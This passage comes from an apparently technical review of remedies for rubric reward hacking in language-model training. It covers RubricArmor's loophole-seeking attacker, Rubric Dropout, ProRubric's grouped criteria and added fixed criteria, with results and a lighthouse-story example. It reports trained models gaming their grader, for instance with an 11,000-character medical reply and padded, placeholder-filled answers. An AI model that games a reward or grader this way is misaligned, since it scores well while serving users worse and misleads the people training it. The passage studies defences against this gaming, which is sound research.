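The explicit lighthouse ending would be a successful attack, because it gets full marks and ends on a moral. The repairer might add "the story doesn't state its moral", which would improve the rubric. But the method looks only for bad responses that pass, and the lighthouse rubric's worst fault is that it scores a good one too low. The quiet ending loses marks from the start, so it would never count as an attack, and the criterion requiring the sender's name could remain after every round.

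The quality judge could even make the rubric worse. If it marks an unresolved ending as a serious flaw, the repairer will add a criterion against such endings to a rubric that didn't have one. The danger is smaller with factual questions. In one of the paper's examples, a response names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia, and nobody would dispute that this is an error.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues used nine sets of questions to test how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. The method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing strong answers, came second with 74.0%.

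RubricArmor needed both to write responses and to try to exploit the rubric with them. Accuracy was 71.7% when it looked for loopholes without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that weren't meant to exploit the rubric. In reinforcement learning with three writers, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

The nine sets cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding, safety and chat, but not stories. The method needs no human labels, but it needs many model calls for each prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and repaired the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses. A small writing model that did all these jobs itself might fail to detect its own weaknesses. EvoRubric's frozen verifier has a similar purpose, but it rejects bad criteria during training.

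### Leaving criteria out at random

A model gains less from a shortcut that earns a reward only some of the time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. It scores all drafts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. The final evaluation uses the whole rubric.

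With the four lighthouse criteria, dropout could remove only one at a time. When it removes the criterion requiring the sender's name, the apology draft and the dull story that names Edith both get full marks. When it removes any of the other three, the dull story still scores higher. So dropout weakens a bad criterion without changing which story scores higher overall.

The paper's mathematics leads to the same conclusion. Dropout shrinks every draft's average advantage by the same factor, but GRPO's rescaling of the scores cancels this out. The remaining effect is noise, which falls mostly on drafts whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Training should therefore reinforce a general improvement more reliably than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

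In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the answers. On the medical questions, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model without dropout peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%.

| Average from step 400 to 600, 8 billion parameters | Medicine | Science |
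|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The best medical score reached during training was about the same with and without dropout. Dropout mainly slowed the decline in quality after that peak. Without it, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A developer who could identify the best moment to stop would gain much less from dropout, but that moment is hard to identify when the only available grader is the one the model has learned to exploit.

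Dropping 60% of the criteria made the late medical results slightly worse than dropping none. The opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the drafts differ, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. The paper suggests that these may be the criteria the writer is learning to game.

Dropout works less well if two criteria reward nearly the same thing. If each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the trick. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit, which further improved the stronger judge's scores in both fields and at every model size. In a lighthouse rubric, "the sea is vivid" and "the story has three sensory details" would belong in one group.

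Dropout is the easiest of these remedies to add. It takes one line of code and no extra calls to the grader, since the grader already marks every criterion. The experiments in *Rubric Dropout* don't include stories, but Motwani and colleagues tested a version of the idea on fiction (the second row of their results). Leaving out criteria raised the win rate on FictionBench by eight points and lowered it on Creative Writing v3 by six.

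*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes how to vary the rubric more deliberately, by deriving new criteria from comparisons between answers during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that these comparisons can't reveal a loophole that none of the answers exploits yet, so they use an attacker to look for loopholes first.

### Criteria that must hold together

Under a weighted sum, a writer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this is a major cause of reward hacking, even when the criteria themselves are good. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit only for complete groups:

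reward = (weight of the groups in which every criterion holds) / (total weight)

In medicine, training a 4-billion-parameter model with the plain sum as the reward raised its score on the kind of criteria used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

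ProRubric raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9, and asking the grader for one overall rating against the whole list gave 36.7. Halving the maximum length of answers left the score at 27.1, so length alone didn't cause the drop. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model brought the score back up, but only by stopping most of the learning.

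Mahmoud and colleagues had linked a similar decline to what their rubrics left out. The grouping experiment shows that how the marks are combined also matters, because the same criteria produced better answers when they had to be met together.

Grouping could make the lighthouse rubric worse, because a story that fails one criterion loses the points for the whole group. Suppose one group contains the changed decision and the sender's name, worth five points together, and the other contains the sensory details and the length limit, worth three. The dull story that names Edith still scores 1.0. The apology draft doesn't name the sender, so its score drops from 0.75 to 0.375. A story in which the letter changes nothing also scores 0.375, whether or not it names the sender, so the rubric no longer separates the apology draft from much weaker stories.

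ProRubric also gives each group a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response does. For the first lighthouse group, this might be "the narrator explains what the story means". A story with the explicit ending would lose five points, even if it included details like salt and lamp oil. Without failure clauses, the medical score fell from 36.8 to 34.5.

Unlike most of the remedies for rubric hacking, ProRubric has results for writing:

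| Training | WritingBench, 4 billion parameters | Creative Writing v3, 4 billion | WritingBench, 8 billion | Creative Writing v3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 27.9 | 53.9 | 36.0 |
| Weighted sum | 64.6 | 35.0 | 68.1 | 38.9 |
| ProRubric | 67.1 | 37.7 | 69.1 | 43.1 |
| Imitating high-scoring responses | 63.9 | 35.5 | 68.2 | 43.8 |

The weighted sum did not cause a collapse in writing. Language-model judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every pair where they had a clear preference. The reason is unclear, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that a writing model may work extra material into the text, while a medical model adds it at the end. ProRubric did somewhat better than the sum on both tests and at both model sizes. At 8 billion parameters, though, imitating good responses without reinforcement learning did about as well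 on creative writing.

Grouping may not have produced the gain. In a separate test on 200 writing prompts, the weighted sum scored 58.4 and ProRubric 64.1. Grouping the original criteria scored only 59.9, and its lead over the weighted sum could be due to chance. A single overall rating against the list scored 66.0. The advantage in writing may therefore come from having the grader consider the text as a whole. This test covered one training run per method and measured general qualities, such as answering the request and avoiding repetition, which are weak evidence of whether a story is good.

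DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the groups once for each prompt before training. It also judged the results. When a different model wrote the groups for one medical run, the physicians' score changed by less than two points.

### Evidence from outside the model

Adding a single well-chosen criterion can sometimes supply a standard that none of the models involved has, which repairing, dropping or regrouping criteria can't do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested adding one fixed criterion to every medical rubric: whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric.

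The added criterion worked because it was close to what the physicians' criteria check, and for that reason the paper doesn't count it as part of the method. Someone had to know what was missing in order to write it. The criterion helped even though the grader applied it badly. A stronger model rejected about half of a sample of the grader's negative verdicts on the untrained model's answers.

An editor could read a few dozen of the model's stories during training and turn recurring complaints into criteria. If the editor keeps complaining that the narrator explains the theme, for example, that complaint can become a criterion for every prompt. This takes far less of the editor's time than marking every draft, and it targets faults the model has. The criteria would reflect one person's taste, but that would also be true if the editor marked every draft.

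Stories by human authors are another source. A rubric author could compare the writer's drafts with a published story written to a similar premise and describe what the published one does better. This could correct both the bias towards model stories that Xia and colleagues found and the fault that RubricArmor misses. If an admired story fails a criterion, the criterion may be a bad one. The comparison has to be about craft, however, or the rubric could require every draft to copy a plot choice from the published story.

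### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Human input or other models | Tested on stories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, as Motwani and colleagues use it | Saturation and unreliable absolute scores | Hand-written criteria; a frozen copy of the writer judges | Yes, with language-model judges |
| Curriculum of criteria, added to pairwise comparison | Overtraining on one criterion and loss of variety | Hand-written criteria; a frozen copy of the writer judges | Yes; human readers preferred the result to the untrained model |
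| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | No human labels; other models write, attack and grade | No |
| Rubric Dropout | Tricks that satisfy one criterion | An existing rubric and a separate grader | Only in Motwani and colleagues' version, with mixed results |
| ProRubric | Easy criteria making up for an important one | An existing rubric; a stronger model groups the criteria | Yes, on writing benchmarks with language-model judges |
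| One fixed criterion added to every rubric | A fault common to many prompts | Someone who knows what the rubrics lack | No, only in medicine |
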